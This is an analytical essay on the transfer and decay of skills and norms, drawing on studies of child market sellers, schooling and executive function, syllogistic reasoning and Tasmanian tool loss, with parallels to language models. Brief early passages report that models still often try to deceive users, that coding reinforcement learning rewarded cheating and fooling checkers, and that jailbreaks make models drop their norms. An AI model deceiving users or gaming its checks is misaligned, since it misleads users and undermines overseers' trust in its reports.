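For the first, Millière and Buckner use a scale from the AI researcher François Chollet. Local generalisation means handling new data of a familiar sort on known tasks, broad generalisation means coping with modest shifts across many tasks and environments, and extreme generalisation means coping with entirely new tasks. In early 2024 they credited models with local and possibly broad generalisation. People who disagree about whether models can solve "new problems" sometimes just mean different points on this scale.

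### Norms as patterns to complete

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, treats people as if they had a language model in their heads. It offers this as a useful way of talking, without claiming that people really are like this. In this account, a person deciding what to do in effect answers three questions: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person like me do in a situation like this?

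In their example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that Bob asked her to save it for him, she eats the banana. If she remembers that eating apples is forbidden, she will probably avoid apples on other occasions too.

Their definitions of convention and sanction both rest on imagining a change to someone's memory and seeing whether an action becomes less likely:

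$$p(a \mid z(o, m')) < p(a \mid z(o, m))$$

Here $a$ is an action, such as saying "hello", $o$ is what the person observes, $m$ is their memory, $z$ is what the observation and memory together bring to mind, and $m'$ is an altered memory. Suppose that in $m'$ everyone who used to say "hello" said "duck duck duck" instead. The person is sensitive to convention if this change makes them less likely to say "hello" than before, and more likely to say "duck duck duck" than "hello". If $m'$ instead differs from $m$ only in that someone disapproved after one of the hellos, and this makes the person less likely to say "hello", they are sensitive to sanctions. A norm exists when people across a society, including strangers, conventionally approve of a behaviour or disapprove of the alternative.

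On this theory, people can learn a norm from disapproval aimed at anyone. Someone who hears gossip about a neighbour's disgrace learns the norm without having broken it. Text is therefore a better source of norms than one might expect from Heyes's emphasis on smiles and scowls, because novels, reviews and online arguments are full of people approving and disapproving of one another.

Learning about sanctions is different from being subject to them, however. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that a population with an established norm will tend to keep it, and that newcomers will adopt it if they can recognise sanctions and complete patterns in much the same way as everyone else. They don't prove either conjecture, and their reasons for both depend on sanctions being applied regularly. A chatbot in a private conversation is outside that population, and the only person there to approve or disapprove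 is the user, who may want it to break the norm. *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026) by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues similarly argues that the norms and institutions that make it tolerably safe to delegate work to people don't yet constrain models that carry out tasks.

This is a much better reason to expect decay without upkeep in models than the four-line argument provides. But it depends on how much training has already built into the model. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit norms, which guide behaviour automatically, such as how close to stand to someone. Patients with damage to the front of the brain sometimes lose implicit norms. They can still behave appropriately by remembering rules, but this takes effort and often fails. In a model, an explicit norm corresponds to a sentence in the prompt, and an implicit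 norm corresponds to a change to the weights. If the parallel holds, norms in the weights should survive pressure better than instructions do.

However, users can often get a model to drop its values just by asking. The same weights can make it behave like a saint or a psychopath, depending on the character the prompt describes. Leibo and colleagues therefore think of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developer forbids, as making it forget which part it should be playing. The norm is still in the weights, but the model's answer to "what kind of person am I?" has changed. So training a norm into the weights may not help much if the model follows it only in one role.

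Leibo and colleagues count the rules of logic as norms and say that these, too, depend on sanctioning. This seems too strong for reasoning whose results can be checked. Bad arithmetic gives the wrong change whether or not anyone disapproves. Their own theory allows for such cases, since they describe skilled woodworking as something people encourage but would reproduce anyway, because the furniture stands up. Checking one's sums resembles woodworking in this respect. Admitting uncertainty in an essay resembles it less, and being fair to a stranger may not resemble it at all. We would therefore expect reasoning norms in mathematics and programming to need the least sanctioning to persist.

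### Could learning every human concept make good conduct easier?

In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, Davidad and Gabriel (2026) debate a view that is nearly the reverse of the four-line argument. A natural abstraction is a concept that very different learners would all arrive at because of how things are, as aliens would presumably arrive at integrals. Davidad, who works on AI safety, thinks goodness is one. On this view, the most efficient way for a model to become capable is to learn practically all human concepts and "correct" them by finding more coherent explanations. A model that does this will also correct people's moral concepts, which should make it much easier to get the model to behave well. What it learned from culture would end up more coherent than any one person's version of it.

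Gabriel replies that neither humans nor models have found such an abstraction. People reason fairly well about right and wrong in situations close to their ordinary experience, but outside it their morals "fail massively". Gabriel argues that if morality were like integration, people would by now have agreed on solutions to whole classes of moral problems. Davidad answers that people could find the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral.

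The evidence for Davidad's view is thin. It is largely impressions from long conversations with models, and Davidad admits that a belief acquired this way ought to make others suspicious. Leibo and colleagues would also reject the view's starting point. They think societies contain deep moral disagreements that more thought wouldn't remove, so there may be no single coherent thing for a model to converge on. In that case, reconciling everybody's concepts would mean choosing between them.

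Davidad also concedes that models don't reliably act on the abstraction and still often try to deceive users. Davidad partly blames reinforcement learning on coding tasks, which rewarded cheating and so linked coding with amoral behaviour. Davidad compares the models to a calculus student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in the exam, though different mistakes from those of a student who doesn't understand it. This is a fair point about skills, but norms are harder, because someone can understand what honesty requires and lie anyway. Even if Davidad is right about what models have learned, it remains to be shown that they act on it when it is inconvenient.

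### How models differ from human learners

Models lack the starter kit that keeps children near teachers and makes them care about approval. A child whose upbringing partly fails still wants company and will probably pick up some norms from somebody, whereas a model gets only the lessons its developer arranges. But a model also doesn't inherit hunger, fatigue or jealousy, which explain many human lapses.

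Language models also learn mostly from text, whereas a child has live teachers who can see that the child has misunderstood and try again. Post-training restores some of this feedback, because people rate the model's own answers, but the raters are not a cross-section of the culture. Leibo and colleagues compare them to a jury, since a company can instruct them to apply its rubric and set aside their own preferences. The resulting model often has the manners of a corporate customer service representative. Such training may give a model firm habits in the situations the rubric covers and little guidance elsewhere.

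The pretraining text of Olmo 3 is several hundred times as long as the roughly seven billion words a person would read in 80 years at 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day. The variety in that much text ought to help with transfer, because the same idea appears in many wordings and settings. It may help less with norms. A person usually grows up with one or two sets of norms and feels that they are simply right, whereas a model learns hundreds of incompatible sets, together with the cues that show which one applies. A few words may therefore be enough to switch it from one set to another.

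Finally, many models are also trained on problems whose answers are checked, far more than any pupil could attempt. This should improve their reasoning beyond what imitation can achieve, and it may be the best reason to doubt predictions based on pretraining alone. But the check usually covers only the result, so this training doesn't reinforce norms that lower the score, such as admitting that a problem is too hard, unless the developer rewards them separately. It will also reward any available way of fooling the checker.

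### Three hypotheses and their predictions

These arguments suggest three hypotheses about what a model has learned. The first is that it has stored patterns. In the extreme case it would be like Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by looking up replies a large team wrote in advance. Millière and Buckner treat this as the hypothesis that evidence must rule out. Smoothing makes it less crude, since a model can blend the patterns it has stored. The second hypothesis is that the model has a setting-bound skill, a real method that it uses only where the situation resembles training, like the market seller who can't do the same sums at school. The third is that it has a general skill, which would work wherever the problem has the right structure. For example, someone who understands what a prime number is can continue the series past the end of any list they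 have seen.

Different hypotheses may hold for the same model in different subjects, so a result in arithmetic may be weak evidence about ethics. A drop in score is also ambiguous if the new version of a problem is harder, so it helps to know how much people's scores drop after the same change.

Davidad takes the finding about insecure code as evidence that models generalise norms broadly, because narrow training in bad conduct could hardly spread so far if models stored each piece of conduct separately. That seems right, and it means that a general norm could hold up in new settings and still be easy to damage everywhere at once.

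| What the model has learned | Reworded problems | New problems | Pressure to break a norm | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored patterns | Scores fall as the wording moves away from familiar text | Failure, unless a familiar answer happens to fit | Conduct varies with phrasing, following whatever usually comes next in similar text | Patchy losses, with untouched patterns surviving |
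| Setting-bound skill | Scores hold in the trained format and fall outside it | Success on new cases of the trained kind, failure on other kinds | Norms hold under the kinds of pressure that training covered | The old behaviour may vanish in the new setting and persist in the old one |
| General skill | Almost no change | Scores fall only as problems get harder | Ability survives, but conduct depends on whether the norm is general too | Changes, good or bad, appear in many settings at once |

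## Field and training studies: do human reasoning skills transfer?

How much a model's failure on an altered problem should worry us depends partly on how well people cope with the same sort of change, and they often cope badly. Some market sellers can't do at school the sums they do at the market, and researchers have now tested more than a thousand children who sell in markets.

### Arithmetic at the market and at school

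In the 1980s, a study of five young street vendors in Brazil found that they calculated well and flexibly at work. A much larger study, *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 1,436 children who worked in the markets of Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 schoolchildren with no experience of selling.

The researchers sent people to the stalls to pose as customers and ask for awkward quantities. One might buy 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilo and 1.4 kilos of onions at 15. The child had to work out 16 rupees and 21 rupees, add them to get 37, and give change from a 200-rupee note. If the child got it wrong, the customer asked them to check. Over three such sales, 95 to 98 per cent of the children in Kolkata and 96 to 99 per cent of those in Delhi were right by the second try. In Delhi one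 child used a calculator, and nobody wrote anything down.

The same children then took a standard Indian written test. Only 32 per cent in Kolkata and 15 per cent in Delhi could divide a three-digit number by a single digit. Most had been in school long enough to learn how. Only 13 per cent of the Kolkata children had left before the end of the year in which schools teach division. Reading the numbers wasn't the obstacle either, since only 3 per cent solved a similar problem when interviewers in Kolkata read it out.

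Division is a slightly unfair comparison, because a seller has to multiply, add and subtract but seldom has to divide. Subtraction is fairer. Nearly all these children could give change from 200 rupees, yet only about half of them, in either city, passed the written test of subtracting one two-digit number from another. (The market scores are a little generous, since in Delhi the researchers accepted answers that a child had rounded by up to five rupees, as sellers there usually do.)

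The awkward quantities made it unlikely that the sellers simply knew their prices by heart. The researchers tested this further by describing five imaginary sales to the Delhi children, each less like their own work than the one before. When the sale involved the child's own goods at the usual price, 96 per cent got it right by the second try. With a new price, 88 per cent did, and with a second, unfamiliar item added, 69 per cent did. The fourth sale had a single item that was new to the child and priced in an unfamiliar way, such as by the piece instead of by weight, and 63 per cent got it right. With two such items, 61 per cent did.

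Most of the children could still handle a sale unlike any they made, so they had not just memorised answers. But they did slightly worse on the fourth problem than on the third, even though the fourth had fewer steps, which suggests that unfamiliarity itself makes a problem harder.

The children also used pen and paper more often as the problems became less familiar. Only 4 per cent used them when the item came from their own stall, compared with 29 per cent for two items priced in the familiar way, 41 per cent for two priced in an unfamiliar way, and 58 per cent for sums with no story. Banerjee and colleagues think that problems that look like schoolwork prompt these children to use school methods, which they never mastered. If that is right, the children still have a good method when they fail but don't use it.

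When asked, many of the sellers described a sound method, such as working out 11 × 43 as 10 × 43 plus another 43. Hints to round the numbers, or to imagine the sum as a sale, made no measurable difference, even though the written procedures taught in school also depend on splitting numbers into tens and units.

Several other remedies also failed to help. Banerjee and colleagues offered some of the Delhi children ten rupees for each correct answer, but they did no better than children paid a fixed amount. Starting with market problems, or telling the children how good young sellers are at mental arithmetic, seemed to reduce their stress but didn't improve their subtraction.

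The Delhi schoolchildren came from government schools near the markets. The researchers set up a pretend market in the classroom, with plastic goods and money, and gave the children the same written test and the same imaginary sales.

| Task in Delhi | Market sellers | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Three sales, real for the sellers and pretend for the schoolchildren | 96%, 99%, 97% | 63%, 51%, 69% |
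| Five imaginary sales, on average | 76% | 96% |
| Written subtraction | 51% | 76% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |

This is roughly the reverse of the sellers' pattern. But the schoolchildren did better than the sellers on the imaginary sales, so they could apply school arithmetic to a story about a market. However, they needed the unlimited time and paper they were given. On average, each child wrote down 102 numbers during the exercises. Some worked out 24 × 8 by writing 24 eight times and adding, or by making tally marks. In a later round, when the researchers took away the paper and set a time limit, only 10 per cent gave the right change in the pretend market.

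That round also included a word problem meant to feel familiar to both groups. Vishal goes to the market with 200 rupees and buys 450 grams of peas at 100 rupees a kilo and 200 grams of tomatoes at 90 rupees a kilo. The child has to work out, without paper, that he has 137 rupees left. On the first try, 36 per cent of the sellers and 1 per cent of the schoolchildren got it right. Sellers who were still at school did almost twice as well on plain sums as those who had left, but no better on the word problem. This is fairly direct evidence that what they learned in school did not transfer to market problems.

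The paper's title overstates how clean the split is. When the researchers set the same sums with and without a story, the sellers got 72 per cent right with the story and 64 per cent without. The schoolchildren did worse with the story (73 per cent) than without it (78 per cent). These effects are real but small, so most of the gap between 97 per cent and 15 per cent must come from other differences between a sale and a school test, such as the operations involved, the size of the numbers, and which method the child tries first.

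### Switching rules in Kunene

Careful reasoning depends on executive functions, such as the ability to drop one rule and follow another. Psychologists would have been far less likely to say that schools teach this ability than that they teach arithmetic. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) point out in *The cultural construction of "executive function"* that nearly all the evidence about how these functions develop comes from children who go to school and whose parents did too.

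Four groups of children aged 3 to 18 took standard tests. One group was 76 children in the UK. Another was 73 Tsimane children in Bolivia, who went to school but typically shared no language with their teachers. The other two groups came from closely related peoples in the Kunene region, on the border of Namibia and Angola. Of these children, 70 attended good schools and 64 had never been to school.

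In the best-known test, a child sorts cards by one feature, such as colour, and the experimenter then asks them to sort the same cards by another, such as shape. In Western studies, nearly all three-year-olds carry on with the first rule, and nearly all five-year-olds switch. All the UK children over ten switched, as did all but one of the 41 schooled Kunene children over ten. But 6 of the 31 Bolivian children over ten kept to the old rule, as did 7 of the 20 unschooled Kunene children (35 per cent). Seven children is a small number, but they had all sorted the cards correctly by the first rule, so they had understood at least that much of the game, and they were at least twice the age at which Western children normally pass.

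In an earlier study, from the 1960s, John Gay and Michael Cole asked unschooled Kpelle farmers in Liberia to sort cards that differed in the shape, colour and number of the figures on them. The farmers were adults who ran their farms and households well, and all of them managed a first sort. But even with unlimited time and repeated explanations, 35 per cent never sorted the cards by a second feature, and 84 per cent never sorted them by a third.

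Memory for lists of words also differed. Only seven of the 207 children outside the UK could repeat more than four words, compared with 27 of the 76 UK children, even though the UK children were younger on average. Kroupin and colleagues suggest that repeating more than four words requires a deliberate strategy, such as silently rehearsing the list, and that children may not develop such strategies unless something like school requires them.

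Two errors in the paper could mislead readers who look only at the numbers. The table that compares the other groups with the schooled Kunene children has its row labels in the wrong order, so the UK children's lead over the schooled Kunene children appears as a lead for the unschooled Kunene children. According to the results section, 50 per cent of the Bolivian children and 22 per cent of the unschooled Kunene children could *not* repeat two words in reverse order. But according to the discussion, a large majority of children without good schooling couldn't do it, which fits only if those percentages are for the children who could.

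With the labels corrected, the results are less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. Schooled Kunene children were clearly better than unschooled ones at switching rules and at a game that required making the opposite gesture to the experimenter's. They were not clearly better at repeating words in order, or at naming as many animals or foods as they could in two minutes. The Bolivian children, despite their poor schooling, repeated slightly longer lists than the schooled Kunene children did. The UK children named about 13 more items than the schooled Kunene group, which may just reflect a larger vocabulary. Attending lessons can't explain all of the UK children's advantage. Growing up among schooled adults, books and quizzes probably contributes too.

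Kroupin and colleagues don't think the unschooled children are impaired. Ten-year-olds in rural Kunene look after livestock and younger siblings, which nobody would ask of a five-year-old in Nottingham. Kroupin and colleagues imagine a Himba psychologist who treats herding as a basic test of attention and finds that children in Boston do badly on it. Joseph Henrich, a co-author, says in Harvard Gazette's *Taking a second look at executive function* (2025) that people in the region can look at a cow's face and name its owner. On a less arbitrary test of flexible thinking, mostly unschooled Himba adults had outperformed schooled Westerners.

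Two groups of critics replied in 2026 with nearly opposite arguments. Mazzaferro, Obradović and colleagues (2026), in *The case for contextually grounded executive function measurement*, argue that tests made for Western children don't validly measure executive function anywhere else. They think the study does little more than add to the large body of evidence that poorly suited tests miss what children can do.

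*Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts* (Niebaum, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the tests do measure something in these children. Scores rose with age in both Kunene groups and in Bolivia. Among the children at school, those with better scores tended to do better in maths and reading. Niebaum stresses that 17 of 18 such associations stayed positive after allowing for years of schooling, but only six remained statistically significant, and none of the six involved the card-sorting test. The rise with age among children who had never been to school is more interesting, because lessons can't explain it.

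In *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2026) accept that executive function can be both universal and culturally specific, but they reject the idea that a test is fair only if it feels familiar. A Himba girl who herds goats today may well start school next year, and then it will matter how she manages arbitrary rules. They also read Niebaum's associations differently, as a sign that card sorting and school mathematics draw on the same learned skill of handling arbitrary symbols. Nobody tested the unschooled children on anything outside the laboratory, such as herding, so the data can't show whether the scores predict anything in their own lives.

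The two groups disagree about why the children failed. If Mazzaferro and colleagues are right, the children have the ability but don't show it in a strange setting, which is a failure to transfer. If Kroupin and colleagues are right, the children never acquired part of what the test requires, so they had nothing to transfer. A good way to tell which is right is to change how the problem looks and see whether the ability appears.

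### The colour of bears

In the early 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria gave simple syllogisms to villagers in Uzbekistan, many of whom couldn't read. He told them that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. One villager replied that they had never seen those bears and so didn't know. Others guessed or answered from what they knew of the world. Few used what Luria had just told them. He linked reasoning from the given statements to literacy, but people in Uzbekistan who could read had generally learned at school, so he couldn't tell whether literacy or schooling mattered.

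Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole were able to study literacy separately from schooling among the Vai of Liberia, who have their own script. The Vai learn it from friends and relatives, without going to school, and use it for letters and records. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Scribner and Cole compared people who read only this script with people who had been to English-language schools and people who couldn't read at all. Reading Vai improved some skills close to its uses, such as giving clear instructions to somebody who isn't there. It didn't make people better at syllogisms, but schooling did, especially in how they explained their answers, which they were more likely to justify from the premises than from experience.

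Schooling may add quite little to the ability to reason from premises one knows to be false. In *Reality or Fantasy*, Maria Dias and Paul Harris gave children syllogisms whose premises contradicted what the children knew. In three experiments, the children reasoned significantly better when the experimenter presented the premises as make-believe. *Logical reasoning and fantasy contexts* (Dias, Roazzi and colleagues, 2005) extended this to five-year-olds in England and Brazil, including poor Brazilian children who had never been to school. The make-believe setting removed the difference between children with and without schooling.

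The same thing works with adults. In *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises* (2005), Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Harris tested adults who had never been to school and couldn't read, and others who had a little schooling. With a minimal prompt, both groups answered from experience, much as Luria's villagers had. When asked to imagine that the premises were about a distant planet, both groups reasoned better and appealed to the premises.

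Since a sentence about a planet can't teach anybody logic, these adults must already have been able to draw the conclusion. They lacked a convention that schools teach without stating it, which is that when somebody sets a problem, you accept what they say and reason from it, whether or not it is true. Children seem to pick this up gradually. Dias (1992) found that children from five to nine needed the support of make-believe to reason from strange premises, while children from about ten could do so without it.

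In the terms used so far, the villagers had the reasoning skill but lacked one reasoning norm. They were following a different norm when they wouldn't state the colour of bears they had never seen. They were refusing to vouch for a stranger's claim and admitting that they couldn't answer. That is a good rule in most conversations, and we would want a pupil to follow it when a problem leaves out the number of children sharing a bill. The classroom convention overrides it only inside a puzzle.

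Not every difference between schooled and unschooled people disappears so easily. The market sellers' arithmetic didn't improve when the researchers suggested turning a sum into a sale. Most of the children in Kunene who had never been to school couldn't reverse a list of two words, even after as many as four explanations with examples. Kroupin and colleagues contrast syllogisms, where performance is easy to change, with reversing a list, where it is hard to change. Unfamiliarity with a convention explains failures on syllogisms well, but it hardly explains why the children couldn't reverse a list.

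### Who goes to school, and who works

None of these researchers decided who went to school. Henrich calls Kunene "a kind of natural experiment" because some communities there have schools and others don't. That description is generous, since communities with schools may also have better roads, more trade or more contact with towns, and parents who use a school may differ from those who can't or won't. The UK children were visiting a university for a day of science activities, so they are unlikely to be typical either. Kroupin and colleagues say it remains to be confirmed whether schooling causes the differences.

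The Indian study has a similar problem. The schoolchildren in Delhi had completed about one more grade than the sellers, and their families did not need them to work. The sellers' written scores were close to those of other children nearby, so children who work in the markets don't seem to be unusually bad at school arithmetic to begin with. But those who are quick at mental arithmetic may well be more likely to stay, since a family is unlikely to leave the cash with a child who gives the wrong change. In one round the researchers also excluded any child who didn't handle the money. The near-perfect scores at the stalls therefore come from children whom adults already trusted to sell, and we can't assume that a few months on a stall would bring any other child up to their level.

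Selection can't explain everything, however. It affects comparisons between groups, but the most striking result in India is a gap within the same children, who give change correctly at the stall and fail at subtraction in a test. Selection doesn't explain the planet experiments either, because changing the experimenter's wording changed how people reasoned.

A better way to isolate the effect of school on executive function is to compare children of the same age in different grades, often because their birthdays fall on either side of a cut-off date. *School changes minds* (2026), a meta-analysis of 12 studies covering about 1,600 children aged four and a half to nine, found that those in the higher grade did better by 0.24 of a standard deviation. This is good evidence that schooling has a small effect. But it compares a little more school with a little less, so we can't tell from it what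 a whole childhood without school would do. The effects of successive years might add up to a gap like the one in Kunene, or they might fade as children in the lower grade catch up.

### Teaching a rule

Training experiments avoid the selection problem because the experimenter decides who is taught. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers, the principle that a large sample is a better guide to a population than a small one.

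The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society* describes the kind of problem the researchers used afterwards. Catherine has a superb first meal at a restaurant but is disappointed when she returns. Most people look for a cause, such as a new chef or hopes that were too high. The statistical answer is that one meal is a very small sample, and an outstanding one was probably partly luck, so the next is likely to be worse. People with doctorates in science nearly always give a statistical answer of this kind.

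Other people can learn to reason statistically in less than an hour. Fong and colleagues taught some participants the principle in the abstract, using urns and coloured balls, and others through worked examples. Both kinds of teaching led people to reason statistically more often, and better, about a wide range of everyday problems. Those who had seen examples from one area improved just as much in other areas. In the last experiment, the researchers telephoned students taking a statistics course, supposedly for a survey about sport, and found that the course had improved some of their answers.

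This is among the clearest cases of transfer in the literature, and it took less than an hour of teaching, whereas years of school did little for the market sellers. Fong and colleagues suggest that people already have a rough, abstract version of the rule, so teaching only has to improve it. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues had argued in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (1983) that people use this kind of thinking more when the role of chance is obvious and when their culture treats it as the proper way to think about the events. A football fan who would never judge a striker on one match may judge a restaurant on one dinner. If Nisbett and colleagues are right, the training partly taught a norm, that people should think about restaurants the way they already think about football.

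*The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) found a similar pattern for longer training. It compared graduate students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry on everyday problems. Training in psychology and medicine greatly improved statistical reasoning and the ability to spot a confounded comparison. Training in chemistry didn't, presumably because chemists can usually control their experiments well enough not to need those rules. So people seem to transfer the particular rules they practised in their subject, without becoming better reasoners in general.

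In the "Linda problem", people read a description of a politically active woman and judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A 1989 experiment found that training with Venn diagrams reduced such errors on new problems. Truong (2022) got the same result even after disguising the purpose of the training, which makes it less likely that participants were just trying to please the experimenter.

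Results are much worse when the training is further from the test. Far transfer is when learning in one domain improves performance in a distant one, as music lessons are supposed to do for mathematics. Gilbert and Kim (2026) review the meta-analyses in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*. One found that training executive functions greatly improved performance on similar tasks but had no significant effect on distant ones. Two others found that the wider benefits of music lessons disappeared after accounting for study quality. A fourth, from 2019, concluded that "far-transfer effects are small or null" and called this a constant of human cognition. Exceptions include favourable meta-analyses of learning to program and of education in general.

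These findings don't contradict Fong and colleagues, who tested whether people would apply a learned rule to a new subject. People do so fairly readily if the rule is easy to state and they can recognise when it applies. The meta-analyses concern whether practice at one thing strengthens a general capacity that then improves something else, which seldom happens. The market sellers fit neither case neatly, since they knew a rule that applied but a hint wasn't enough to make them use it. One difference is that Fong's participants had no rival method for thinking about restaurants, whereas the sellers had a school procedure for written sums, which they had practised for years and still did badly.

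Gilbert and Kim also analyse a trial that did find far transfer. It randomly assigned 30 schools in the south-eastern United States, with 2,870 pupils, to two versions of a reading programme built around science and social studies. Half the schools ran the programme for three years from first grade, while the others ran it only in third grade. Pupils in the longer programme read better, and they were still ahead in mathematics 14 months after it ended. About half of that mathematics lead was associated with their better reading. This share is less certain than the overall effect because the trial randomised only the programme, not how well each child came to read.

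The result is less surprising given the content of the mathematics test, whose published versions contain no plain arithmetic. In one question, a cafeteria manager ordered 1,251 cartons of milk on Monday, which was 879 more than on Thursday, and the child must work out how many he ordered on Thursday. This takes only an ordinary subtraction, but a child who misreads "more than" will add the numbers instead.

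## Experiments and history: do human skills and norms last without support?

The market sellers and the villagers in Uzbekistan lived among people who already had the skills and norms they relied on. But a skill can disappear when too few people are left to learn it from, and a norm can weaken when nobody enforces it. The evidence on both comes from experiments and from history, where causes are harder to identify.

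### Why a small population might lose a skill

Suppose every young archer in a community tries to copy the best archer's arrows. Most copies will be worse than the original, but a few will be better, through luck or a useful mistake. With many learners, the best copy will probably beat the original, and the next generation can copy that one. With few learners, it probably won't, and the arrows will get worse.

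Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned this idea into a formula. (This is the same Joseph Henrich who later worked on the Kunene study.) The change in a population's average skill from one generation to the next is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta(\varepsilon + \ln N)$$

where $N$ is the number of learners who share know-how, $\alpha$ is how far the most common copy falls short of the original, $\beta$ is how widely the copies vary, and $\varepsilon$ is a constant of about 0.577.

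The formula follows from an assumption about how skill varies. Henrich uses a lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, which has a long tail of unusually good results. Among $N$ people whose skills follow this curve, the best one exceeds the most common level by about $\beta(\varepsilon + \ln N)$. Learners gain that much by choosing the best person to copy, and lose $\alpha$ in the copying. (The average person is a little above the most common level, but the average copy is above the most common copy by the same amount, so these differences cancel.)

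Average skill therefore holds steady or improves only if the number of learners is at least

$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - \varepsilon}$$

If $\alpha/\beta$ is 7, this comes to about 616 people. If it is 9, it comes to about 4,550, so a moderately harder skill needs more than seven times as many learners. In a population of 1,000 with $\beta$ set to 1, the easier skill would improve by 0.48 a generation while the harder one fell by 1.52. (Henrich describes the harder skill as still improving slowly at 4,000 learners, but his formula gives a slight decline there.)

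Variation in learners' mistakes helps, because someone may stumble on an improvement, which can't happen if everyone makes the same mistake. Learning mostly from parents makes skills change more slowly, but it doesn't change the number of people needed to maintain them. If learners copy the best person only a fraction $p$ of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole right-hand side of the first formula is multiplied by $p$.

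Taken literally, the formula means a declining skill could get worse forever, but Henrich assumes that people eventually settle for a simpler tool that a population of their size can sustain.

### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers. The Tasmanians' ancestors had made bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from after about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period. The model allows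 this for skills that are easier to copy.

Henrich estimates that about 800 of the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians alive when Europeans arrived would have been learning any one skill, after excluding children, the old, and whichever sex didn't practise it. That number falls between 616 and 4,550, but the fit is less impressive than it looks because Henrich chose the ratios of 7 and 9 as illustrations and had not measured them for any tool.

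Other archaeologists had suggested that the lost tools were not worth making in Tasmania's climate. Henrich's best reply is a comparison with Tierra del Fuego, which is colder and has a similar mix of seals, birds and shellfish. People there had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn bark canoes. They also stayed in touch with larger populations to the north.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) think there was much less loss to explain, because bone points are the only kind of artefact that the Tasmanians are known to have given up. They argue that the other missing tools may never have reached the island. Bone points are also easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. After giving them up, Tasmanians still wove baskets, built bark canoes and learned a large repertoire of songs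 and dances, all of which are harder. If a shortage of learners destroys the hardest skills first, Tasmanians should have lost those skills before they lost bone points.

This is a serious objection, and Henrich and eight other researchers barely answered it in their reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They said that the whole set of tools that included the bone points should be considered (some may have been for sewing warm clothes) and left the rest for a separate paper. They also pointed out that the theory doesn't depend on Tasmania, but this means that the theory's best-known example is among its less secure ones.

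### Kayaks, bows and a fugitive

The Polar Inuit, or Inughuit, of north-west Greenland are a clearer case of loss. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) report in *The cultural niche* that explorers who wintered with them in the 1850s and 1860s found them without kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters, the pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. The Inughuit couldn't hunt caribou, and they caught few of the plentiful char in local streams. Their snow houses lacked the long entrance tunnels that keep in heat.

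According to Boyd and his co-authors, an epidemic in the 1820s killed the older people who knew how to make these things, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. This would be almost exactly what Heyes fears from epidemics, but the 1820s are too late. *Introducing the North Water* (Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow, 2018) reports that the Inughuit already lacked kayaks, bows and leisters when outsiders first met them, on John Ross's voyage of 1818. An earlier epidemic may have been responsible, or the skills may have faded slowly in a small group that, as Ross recorded, believed it was alone in the universe.

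We know more about the recovery. *Living in an oasis* recounts the journey of Qillarsuaq, who seems to have left southern Baffin Island after a killing in the early 1840s. He killed a second man further north, fled again, and reached the Inughuit with his companions in the early 1860s. The Inughuit had gone without kayaks for more than forty years, despite living beside some of the richest hunting waters in the Arctic, until the newcomers taught them to make kayaks and the other missing tools.

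People can sometimes recover a lost skill from a surviving object. Tongan women once practised a kind of weaving that impressed Captain Cook's expedition, but the technique died out after contact with Europeans. Henrich and colleagues mention in their reply that weavers have begun to reconstruct it from a tattered piece in a museum. Whether a loss is permanent depends largely on whether a copy survives elsewhere, and Henrich's formula leaves this out because it treats the population as closed.

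### Group size in the laboratory

In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues used a computer game to test the effect of group size. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* reports that 366 male students played 15 rounds in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They first watched demonstrations of how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. The net earned more but was easier to get wrong. Afterwards they could see one another's scores and choose whose design to look at.

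By the last round, nobody was making nets in 8 of the 15 pairs, 5 of the 12 groups of four, 2 of the 12 groups of eight, and 1 of the 12 groups of sixteen. Groups of eight and sixteen also finished with tools at least as good as those in the demonstrations.

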